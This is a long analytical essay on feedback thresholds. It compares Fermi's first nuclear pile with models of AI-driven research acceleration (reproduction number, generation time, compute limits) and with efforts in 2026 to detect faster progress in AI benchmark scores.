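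The margin was so small that the original design would have exceeded it. The team had planned a full sphere of about 75 layers, based on estimates of k that Fermi later judged to be 0.003 or 0.004 too low. Low estimates reduced the risk of building a pile too small to work, but increased the risk of building one that reacted too strongly. A rough calculation from Fermi's figures gives a k of about 1.009 for a full sphere of the same average quality with all the cadmium out. The nightly measurements showed the team that they could stop at 57 layers.

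### What made foresight possible

The prediction depended first on a theory of the threshold, which gave a reason to expect different behaviour above a k of one and identified the quantity to watch on the way there. Someone judging only by experience would have expected the pile to level off again after the last step, because every earlier pile had levelled off and so had this one after each previous step.

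The team could also measure k directly while the pile was still safe, because the reciprocal of the neutron count showed how far they were from the threshold. American officials had no comparable measurement of the coronavirus's spread in early 2020.

The instruments worked at such low power levels that even the first quiet period produced usable data. At layer 15, the foil registered 42 counts per minute, equivalent to about ten millionths of a watt, or roughly 1/50,000 of the power at which the first run ended.

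Finally, the physicists could stop the reaction, since any one of the cadmium strips was enough to bring k below one. Besides the automatic rods, Norman Hilberry stood ready with an axe to cut the rope holding an emergency rod, and three men waited above the pile with a cadmium solution. The team also controlled how fast k rose and could hold it just above one while deciding what to do, which nobody can do with an epidemic. With the rod one centimetre past the critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours, so they could make the second quiet period almost as long as they liked and use it to check their calculations.

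None of this ruled out a mistake in the physics. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* quotes official historians who called the choice of site a "gamble" because the experiment was possibly catastrophic and the city was crowded. At half a watt the pile hardly warmed up, so k stayed almost constant and the simple theory applied. An unknown effect that raised k as the reaction grew could have used up the margin. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this risk with the Castle Bravo bomb test, which yielded three times what its designers expected because they had assumed the lithium-7 in the bomb would not react.

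## What crosses one in models of AI research feedback

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the multiplication factor k in Fermi's pile as a return on investment for neutrons, and asks what the return would be if an AI system invested its work in making AI better. The statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky treats whether it would follow as an open question, because the return could be below one.

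If the return is well below one, each gain makes the next so much harder that the process dies out. If it is slightly above one, AI speeds up the economy gradually and people have some chance to react. If it exceeds one even without the loop's slowest steps, such as building chip factories, AI could improve extremely fast, like a prompt-critical reactor, which does not have to wait for delayed neutrons. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent.

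Yudkowsky's comparison of AI to a nuclear pile concerns only how a single pile goes from nearly inert to highly reactive as people add fuel. This is easily confused with a second, unrelated kind of sudden change in nuclear physics, which Grace (2015) distinguishes from it in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. That jump came mainly from replacing chemical energy with nuclear energy, and Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI.

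A more serious objection is that a nuclear pile has two variables, the amount of fuel and the number of neutrons. The fuel determines k, and the neutrons multiply. The simplest AI models have one variable, intelligence, which produces more intelligence, so there is no separate fuel that people could add until k passes one.

The best reply is that AI research also has a second variable, the share of the work that AI can do. A larger share strengthens the feedback loop. People raise this share through ordinary research and larger training runs, much as the physicists added layers to the pile. Improvements in AI also raise it, whereas neutrons could not add layers, so an AI research feedback loop can increase its own k.

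### From a growth equation to a reproduction number

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the loop in two steps: better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and this workforce produces still better AI systems. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, explains how economists usually model this. They start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

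dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of AI software, measured by how much research one unit of computing power can do. L is research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most one, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice as much. The exponent β, which is above zero, allows for ideas getting harder to find as software improves.

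Dividing by A gives the growth rate of software, δL^λ / A^β. With a fixed human workforce, this rate falls as A rises. But if AI does all the research, labour equals computing power times software, L = C × A, and the growth rate becomes

δ C^λ A^(λ−β).

With fixed computing power, growth now speeds up as software improves if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller.

We can read λ/β as a reproduction number, R. In Jones's equation, research labour that grows by 1 per cent a year can sustain software growth of λ/β per cent a year. Once AI does all the research, a doubling of software doubles the research workforce, which supports λ/β further doublings of software.

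When R is below one, the loop amplifies outside growth by a factor of 1/(1 − R), just as chains of infection amplify imported cases. If computing power grows at a steady rate, the AI workforce eventually grows 1/(1 − R) times as fast.

When R is exactly one, an epidemic stays the same size, but AI software keeps improving by the same percentage each year. AI capability already grows below that threshold, and above it the yearly percentage starts to rise.

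Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the two sides of the threshold with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two AI researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, R is 0.63 and the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, R is 1.71 and they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. In theory, infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months. The first doubling takes two months in both cases, so an observer couldn't tell from it which process is under way.

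A loop with an R below one could still be disruptive. If software doubled in the first month after full automation and R were 0.7, each doubling would take 35 per cent longer than the last, but software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year.

### Partial automation

While people still do some of the research, R is lower. If AI supplies a share s of all research labour, a 1 per cent improvement in software raises total labour by only s per cent, so

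R = s × λ/β.

If λ/β is 2, R is 0.2 when AI supplies a tenth of the labour and reaches one when it supplies half. R can therefore rise past one gradually as AI's share of the labour grows, just as an epidemic's reproduction number can when vaccination slowly declines.

This formula treats AI and human labour as interchangeable, but some tasks may need people however much AI labour there is. If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, automating half of them can at most double its output, and automating nine tenths can at most increase it tenfold.

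Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work that a unit of computing power does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually hold back research. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks without adding AI workers. Each kind of progress has its own R, and the smaller R determines whether growth speeds up in the long run. This also answers the one-variable objection more exactly, because AI can improve greatly in one respect while the loop stays below the threshold.

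### Estimates of R

Nobody can yet observe R under full automation, but we can estimate it from human research by counting how many times software doubled for each doubling of research effort. Eth and Davidson collected such estimates from several fields. The table adds two that Tadepalli reports, one of which comes from earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Field | Estimate of R | Range | Reported by |
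|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Chess programs | 0.8 | – | Eth and Davidson |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | – | Eth and Davidson |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | Eth and Davidson |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – | Eth and Davidson |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Tadepalli |
| Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

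Most of these estimates are above one, but several ranges include values below it. Eth and Davidson argue that efficiency figures understate R because they leave out new capabilities, as well as improvements that researchers make after the main training run. Accounting for either could raise R by up to a factor of two, though these adjustments rest more on judgement than on measurement. Their best guess for R, before considering limits on computing power, is about 1 to 4.

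The estimate of 1.07 comes from dividing two growth rates. In Tadepalli's central case, AI efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. The corresponding R for capability is 3.45. In simulations that vary the inputs over their plausible ranges, both values of R exceed one 49 per cent of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the data are poor and come from different periods.

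Efficiency is usually the weaker side, and its growth rate is the largest source of uncertainty. The underlying estimates range from 9 per cent a year to more than threefold a year. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate how strong the feedback loop has been so far, with people still doing much of the work. They multiply three responses: how much research effort improves software, how much better software raises AI capability, and how much greater capability increases research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. With their values for the first two responses, the product exceeds one if each additional index point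 raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

The index rose by 16 points between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a 2026 Anthropic survey, engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if AI gave them no benefit at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this works out at a gain of 9 per cent per point, which corresponds to an R of about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. But they also think each point now adds more than it used to, so the recent value could be higher than the average for the whole period.

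### The shortage of computing power for experiments

Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. The historical estimates of R come from years when computing power for experiments was growing fast. Some of the progress credited to researchers in those estimates may have come from more and larger experiments. If so, a growing AI workforce with the same computers would achieve less than the estimates imply.

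Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. A large AI workforce could also design experiments more carefully, find bugs before running them, and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. It could concentrate on methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts and tools. Even so, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for R to about 0.5 to 2 because of the objection.

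*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the only direct estimate of how easily AI companies can replace computing power with research labour, and the result depends on the model used. In the basic model, the two are good substitutes, so more AI labour could keep progress accelerating. In a version in which experiments grow with the largest AI models, they are hardly substitutes, and extra labour achieves little without extra computing power.

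The two results differ because they make different assumptions about how large a useful experiment must be. Better software reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. If experiments at that level remain informative, the same computers can run more of them every year. But if a useful experiment always takes, say, a hundredth of the computing power of the largest training run, fixed hardware allows the same number of experiments however good the software gets. Eth and Davidson's reply is strong in the first case but weak in the second.

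Work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues supports the pessimistic case. As Tadepalli summarises it, they traced a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 and found that changes whose benefit depends on the scale of computing accounted for a factor of about 2,700, while changes independent of scale accounted for a factor of only 2.6. If hardware had stopped growing in 2012, most of the gain might never have appeared. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers looked for methods suited to large computers because they expected to have them, and would have looked for other methods if hardware had been fixed.

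In practice, AI companies keep buying chips, partly with revenue from better AI, which creates a second, slower feedback loop. AI progress could therefore speed up even if a shortage of computing power kept the software loop below one.

### What is negligible is the change in pace

Unlike an outbreak, which starts from almost nothing, AI research starts from a large human effort that already produces rapid progress. AI labour adds to this effort but makes little difference at first.

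Suppose AI labour starts at 1 per cent of human labour and doubles every six months, and research output grows with the square root of total labour. The last column of the table shows how far research has got ahead of where people alone would have taken it, assuming they would make steady progress.

| Time | AI labour as a share of human labour | Pace of progress | Lead over human-only research |
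|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.005 | 0 |
| 6 months | 2% | 1.01 | 1 day |
| 1 year | 4% | 1.02 | 4 days |
| 18 months | 8% | 1.04 | 9 days |
| 2 years | 16% | 1.08 | 19 days |
| 30 months | 32% | 1.15 | 39 days |
| 3 years | 64% | 1.28 | 77 days |
| 42 months | 128% | 1.51 | 148 days |

In the first two and a half years, AI labour grows 32-fold, but research gets less than six weeks ahead of where it would have been without AI. A company could easily gain or lose that much by changing a release date. The next two doublings of AI labour raise the pace of research from 1.15 to 1.51 times the pace with human labour alone. For the pace to reach twice that of human labour alone, AI labour would have to reach three times human labour if nothing else contributed. The evaluator METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled by autumn 2026.

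AI labour grows on a fixed schedule in this example, so there is no feedback and no threshold. Both appear if software improvements determine the amount of AI labour while human labour and computing power stay constant. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, R is 2 under full automation, and it crosses one when AI supplies as much labour as people do.

| AI labour ÷ human labour | R | Pace of progress (1 at the threshold) |
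|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.32 |

Before the crossing, the pace falls because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI labour. Afterwards it rises by the same amounts, much as infections in a slowly returning disease take as long to recover as they took to decline. If software doubles every six months at the threshold, the table covers three years. In that time AI labour grows a hundredfold and R rises tenfold, but the pace is the same at the end as at the start. A year after the crossing, it is only about 12 per cent above its lowest point.

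Real companies also hire people and buy chips, which would offset the slowdown before the threshold. Progress might then look steady and later speed up a little, with no visible change at the threshold. Measuring AI's contribution to research can therefore give a very different impression of the feedback loop than measuring the pace of progress.

### Hyperbolic growth

Once AI does all the research and R is above one, the pace no longer grows exponentially. Software improvement raises the pace, which brings further improvement sooner. If the growth rate of software starts at g₀, it follows

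g₀ / (1 − t/t*), where t* = 1 / ((λ − β) × g₀).

This curve is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at time t*. Without duplication or diminishing returns, the level of software would follow the same curve, A₀ / (1 − t/t*). It would only have doubled by halfway to t*, quadrupled by three quarters of the way and grown tenfold by 90 per cent. On a chart scaled to show the last stages, most of the curve would look flat.

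The time until t* depends strongly on how far λ exceeds β. Suppose software initially doubles every six months and λ is one. With an R of 2, t* is about 17 months away, and the pace doubles in just under nine months. With an R of 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency, t* is 11 years away, and the pace takes five and a half years to double. If automation had already cut software's doubling time to one month, t* would be less than two years away even with an R of 1.07.

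An early observer of hyperbolic growth has more time than a chart of its final stages suggests. Five-sixths of the course remains when the pace has risen by 20 per cent, but only a tenth remains when it has risen tenfold. Observers who can measure small changes in pace could therefore have much more lead time than those who wait for a large one, as long as the curve keeps its shape.

### How long the loop takes

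No real process reaches infinity, and Ord argues that a loop is unlikely even to follow a hyperbola for long. The equations above assume that every improvement feeds back instantly, but in real loops the feedback takes time. Redesigning the tools and instructions around a model may take seconds, while developing a better way to train models may take months. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

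Ord applies the idea of a generation time, from epidemics and nuclear physics, to AI feedback loops. If each trip round the loop takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number of trips can happen by any date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so growth can't become infinite by then, however large the gains are. In the continuous equations, a software level A that grows at a rate proportional to A² becomes infinite in finite time. If each trip instead takes a fixed time and adds an amount proportional to A², growth is still faster than exponential, but A never becomes infinite.

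Growth can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many trips around the feedback loop to fit into a finite period. Ord illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on computers whose speed they double in two years. At twice the speed, they complete the next doubling in one year, the following one in six months, and so on, reaching infinity after four years. The speed follows the hyperbola exactly. Halfway through it has only doubled, and nearly all the growth comes in the last few months.

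Building a chip factory will always take some time, and training a model may too. Eth and Davidson reply that software can shorten training. If software became 30 times as efficient, a company could give its next model ten times as much effective training in a third of the time. They expect long training runs to delay an explosion more than prevent one. Ord agrees that generation times may fall a long way, but thinks each is likely to reach a minimum.

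He therefore considers the following course plausible:

1. AI improves exponentially at a rate set by human research.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so the growth rate climbs.
3. The generation time reaches its floor, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. AI approaches some limit on its ability, and growth slows down.

The second quiet period would fall early in the second phase, when the growth rate has begun to rise but is still close to the human rate. As in a reactor, the generation time affects the lead time at least as much as R does. Months-long training runs slow the loop much as delayed neutrons slow a reactor, and the danger increases if the loop can sustain itself through faster steps alone. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

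### What local measurements can show

Suppose a company finds that a 1 per cent improvement in its AI now raises the speed of further improvement by more than 1 per cent. In the standard equation with constant exponents, this would mean that growth is heading for infinity. But Ord shows that if the exponents can change, no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion. The outcome depends on how the speed of improvement varies with AI's level over the whole future range, and weak growth in one part of that range can be followed by strong growth in another.

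AI could improve faster than exponentially for ever without its capability becoming infinite in a finite time. This would happen if it improved by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the growth rate kept rising in equal steps.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how a loop above one could fall back below one. Suppose the computing needed to train a model has two parts, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Progress speeds up at first, but once that part needs little computing, the other accounts for nearly all of the total and the acceleration ends. Some improvements also have a low limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. The loop would appear self-sustaining if it were measured during such a burst of growth.

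A measured R below one can also mislead, because a company might measure an R of 0.6 shortly before AI learns to do the tasks that had been holding research back. Ord still counts local measurements as evidence, but also advises looking at how the measured value is changing and how far the generation time could fall. Near the threshold, small differences in R lead to very different outcomes, and measurements of AI ability are still rough.

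The choice of scale also makes growth hard to judge, because the same progress can look steady on one measure and fast-growing on another. As chess programs improve, their ratings rise roughly in a straight line, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Ord's conditions for growth to become infinite are the same for a measure and its logarithm, but they concern the far end of the curve and give little help in judging its first few years.

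Whether growth reaches infinity matters less in practice than it may seem. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate. Ord notes that this would already bring many of the dangers of an explosion.

### Whether the second quiet period would be real

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares AI progress to a colony of bacteria that doubles every hour, staying invisible for a day or two and then covering the whole dish within hours. The comparison fits AI's effect on the pace of progress better than it fits AI itself, which is easy to see. By the time R reaches one, AI supplies half of all research labour if λ/β is 2, and 93 per cent if it is 1.07. Employees would almost certainly notice shares that large, although they might not know whether the loop had become self-sustaining.

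This supports the view of gradualists such as the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. On this view, weaker loops will have visible effects first, and companies and governments will see them grow. He expected the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

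R is likely to rise gradually if AI takes over research a little at a time and can replace people at any task. A gradual rise is less likely if a few tasks hold back the rest. Better AI might then speed up research very little for years, until it could do the last of those tasks and R rose steeply, as it does when a final mutation lets a virus spread between people. The quiet period before R passes one would be long, and the quiet period just after could be short or missing.

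A feedback loop that raises its own R also shortens the second quiet period. Improvements can increase AI's share of research and cut the generation time, so later increases in pace come sooner. An early month without visible change would be weaker evidence of safety than a similar month in a steadily growing epidemic, because less time might remain than the past growth rate suggests.

The models therefore make a second quiet period plausible but don't establish how long it would last. It would be longest if R rose slowly and stayed near one, as several estimates suggest it might, and if computing power kept limiting research. It would be shortest if AI suddenly removed a bottleneck or made training much faster. In either case, people would probably already know that AI was doing a great deal of research, but they would be likely to see an almost unchanged pace of progress and mistakenly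 conclude that the feedback loop was too weak to matter.

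## Spring 2026: looking for a change of pace in AI capability scores

If a feedback loop in AI research grows stronger, new AI models should eventually improve faster. Outsiders can look for this in published test scores. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that the upward trend in its models' scores had steepened with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company and several outside analysts then tried to work out whether progress had sped up or this one model was unusual.

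### Putting many tests on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for AI models. Most benchmarks are informative for only a few years at best, because nearly every model fails them at first and later nearly every model gets close to full marks. To follow progress for longer, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

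score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50 per cent when C equals D. If α is 1, one more unit of capability raises the score to 73 per cent, and a second unit raises it to 88 per cent. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all 1,324 known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests. The fit does not use release dates, so if capability rises in a straight line over time, that trend was not built into the method.

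The research group Epoch AI publishes an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150. Anthropic built its own version from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores can't be compared directly with the public ones. Mythos Preview's score had a wide margin of error because most of these benchmarks were too easy for it. A model that gets nearly everything right may be slightly or far better than the test requires.

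### One model above the line and one on it

Anthropic introduced its index on 7 April in the Mythos Preview system card, the report it published with the model. It chose a breakpoint date, fitted one straight line to the scores before that date and another to the scores after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The slope rose 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), and 4.3-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

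Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days later. Its system card fits a single line to the eight Claude models that had set company records up to Opus 4.6. The line rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that rate, while Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above, within the usual scatter.

A model can score far above the trend line because progress has sped up, or because of a one-off gain after which progress continues at the old pace. One such model is not enough to tell which has happened. Later models' scores can reveal the difference, but Anthropic's slope calculation leaves out any model that does not set a new company record. The 4.3-fold figure was therefore unaffected by Opus 4.7 and by May's Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic (2026) also judged to be no advance on Mythos Preview. The old trend line would not reach Mythos Preview's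 score until about mid-September, so a Claude model exactly on trend before then could not have lowered the ratio.

### A larger model, different tests or faster research

The simplest explanation is that Mythos Preview was bigger than earlier models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd took its price, about five times theirs, as a sign that it was also about five times as large. A company can't repeat such an increase every few months, so this would be a one-off gain. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the return to the trend line as support for this view.

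If AI had already sped up all of Anthropic's research, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. That it didn't is reasonable evidence against a general speed-up before April. It is weak evidence about how much Mythos Preview itself sped up later work, because models take months to develop and Opus 4.7 followed so soon.

Anthropic called the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty in its result. Outsiders who converted the company's scores to the public scale put Mythos Preview at about 161, close to the trend for all companies. The conversion used Anthropic's own data, so it was not an independent test, and Todd thought 161 was probably slightly too high. His best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more long autonomous tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top of the public index. He gave more weight to Anthropic's version because he considered the coding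 tasks more relevant to a feedback loop.

Indices for single subjects show how much the mix of tests can change the result. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of trend. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering. That six-point difference is about as large as Mythos Preview's lead over the old trend.

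The third explanation is that AI was doing enough of the research to speed it up. Anthropic rejected this, mainly because interviews with the people involved traced the identifiable gains to human research, with no significant help from AI. The company kept the details confidential but gave external reviewers more information. It also checked several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

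Anthropic also pointed out that the scores are backward-looking. Any AI help in developing Mythos Preview came from earlier models, and its own help would show up only in the scores of its successors. This is a good reason not to credit Mythos Preview with the jump in scores, but it also means that a stronger feedback loop would show up in capability scores only after at least one more round of development.

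Todd considered chance and an unusually large training run the most plausible explanations, but did not rule out the others. He thought AI had made researchers more productive, though not by enough to explain the jump. He also left open the possibility that models were learning general skills for long tasks, such as planning and correcting their own errors. Progress on such tasks could then keep speeding up even if research did not.

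He also looked at revenue, which is harder to inflate than a test score. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from a changing mix of companies, similar to the changing mix of variants when Alpha spread. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. Anthropic's growth was also exceptionally fast in early 2026, but Todd doubted it could last. He concluded it was too early to tell, and proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend.

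### Comparing curves by their forecasts

In the same month, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the broader question of whether progress had sped up at any time since 2023. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, and METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon so that steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line.

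Epoch compared eight possible shapes for each measure. Three were a single straight line, a line with one bend, and separate lines for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. The other five were curves that steepen over time. The one that steepens fastest was a hyperbola, the shape that models of full research automation produce when R is above one.

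A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so Epoch judged each curve by its forecasts. It fitted the curves to the earlier scores and measured how far their forecasts were from the scores of the next six months. It repeated this, adding one more score to the earlier group each time, until the data ran out. It also checked whether removing single scores or short stretches of data changed the ranking, to see which curves were nearly as good as the best one.

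Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. On those three, separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted scores best, with an immediate jump when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted scores best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on such conditions. It also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

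The acceleration that Epoch found began in 2024, and people caused it by inventing a new way to train models. A faster pace therefore does not by itself show that AI is improving AI. The three measures also consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and companies can train models on the results. Progress on other work may not have accelerated as much.

Several steepening curves predicted almost as well as the two separate straight lines, so the test couldn't show what would happen next. The two lines imply that the pace rose once and then stayed constant, whereas a hyperbola implies that it keeps rising without limit.

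Even the date of the 2024 change depends on the method. Reasoning models first appeared in September, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which looks for a single change in slope, finds a 90 per cent acceleration in April. For METR's time horizon, it finds a 40 per cent acceleration in October.

### Why a gradual acceleration is hard to see

Suppose an index has been rising by 14 points a year, and the scores of new models scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. A model stands out when it is about two standard deviations, or 4 points, above the trend.

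If the pace suddenly doubles, scores gain an extra 14t points in t years. The gap reaches 4 points after about three and a half months. If the pace instead rises steadily from 1 to 2 over a year, the extra gain is

14 × t²/2 = 7t².

This takes about nine months to reach 4 points, by which time the pace is already near 1.8.

| Months since the change began | Points above trend, sudden doubling | Points above trend, gradual rise | Pace during the gradual rise |
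|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 10.5 | 3.9 | 1.75 |
| 12 | 14.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |

More precise scores help less when the change is gradual. Halving the scatter to 1 point halves the wait to detect a sudden doubling, to less than two months, but shortens the wait to detect a gradual doubling only from nine months to a little over six.

The example also assumes that analysts know the old trend exactly and that a new model is always available to test. In practice, the public index had a new record holder only about every seven or eight weeks between September 2024 and June 2026. Epoch AI's 90 per cent prediction interval for future record scores allows for both scatter and uncertainty about the trend. If the pace had doubled on 9 June 2026, scores following the new trend would not have risen above this interval until mid-November.

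A feedback loop that has only just passed the threshold would be even harder to detect. In the earlier model of research with fixed computing power, the pace is 12 per cent higher a year after R passes one. Over that year, the acceleration adds about half a point to an index that would otherwise rise by 14 points.

### How choosing the breakpoint afterwards creates false alarms

Analysts can shorten the wait by reacting to smaller deviations, but will then raise more false alarms. Ho and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. Their method found the best-fitting breakpoint and raised an alarm if the slope after it was steep enough compared with the slope before. When the pace of every model doubled, the method usually detected the change within two to three months.

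When nothing had changed, the same method raised an alarm 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the noise and the length of the record. Random scatter nearly always makes some stretch look steeper than the one before it, and a search for the best breakpoint tends to find that stretch. If someone gave an acceleration a one-in-ten chance before seeing the scores, an alarm should raise that chance only to about 23 per cent, even if the method never misses a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues recommend using alarms as a reason to investigate, alongside other evidence.

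Testing every new model against the trend also produces false alarms, as ranking hundreds of virus strains did. With seven new records a year, there is about a 15 per cent probability that at least one will be two standard deviations above the trend by chance.

Anthropic's 4.3-fold figure was especially sensitive to errors in the scores because only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview. Over two months, an error of 2 points in one score changes the slope by 12 points a year, almost as much as the earlier trend's slope. Anthropic tested whether each earlier model would also have looked like a break in the trend when it was new. It concluded that the trend had bent upward, but that the size of the bend varied considerably with the data and method.

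The measured change of pace also depends heavily on where the record starts and ends. The table shows how many times faster Epoch's public scores for Claude models rose after Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) than before it, using only the first and last score in each period.

| Start of the earlier period | Later period ends 9 June 2026, with the release of Claude Fable 5 | Later period ends 1 September 2026, with Fable 5 still the best Claude model |
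|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Someone could choose 2.6 to argue for a dramatic acceleration or 1.2 to argue against one. Fixing the dates and the alarm level before the next model comes out prevents this, but it doesn't make the scores more precise.

### What later scores showed

The next releases, which Todd had been waiting for, stayed close to the earlier trend, at least on the public index. A line through the eleven record scores from September 2024 to March 2026 rises by 13.4 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro beat this line by 2.3 points in April, and Claude Fable 5 beat it by 1.4 points in June. In mid-July the line rose above Fable 5's score, which was still the record in Epoch's data of 1 September.

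These scores make the steepest reading of the spring jump, 67 points a year, very unlikely. At that rate, scores would have risen by about 12 points between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. If the unofficial estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview is right, they rose by about 1.5, less than the old trend would have added. Using all the records up to June, Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

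According to Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra later took the record with 166. The straight line reaches 166 in late September, and that score falls inside Epoch's prediction interval for any date from September to mid-December. Small differences from the line mean little, because Epoch recalculates the whole index as new results arrive. Between the September data and Lee's analysis, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 161 to 162.

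A high score also doesn't measure how much of a real job a model can do. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 later led the index, but when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, none met Epoch's standard for employees. A benchmark index could miss a change in AI's ability to do research if the change came from skills the benchmarks don't test.

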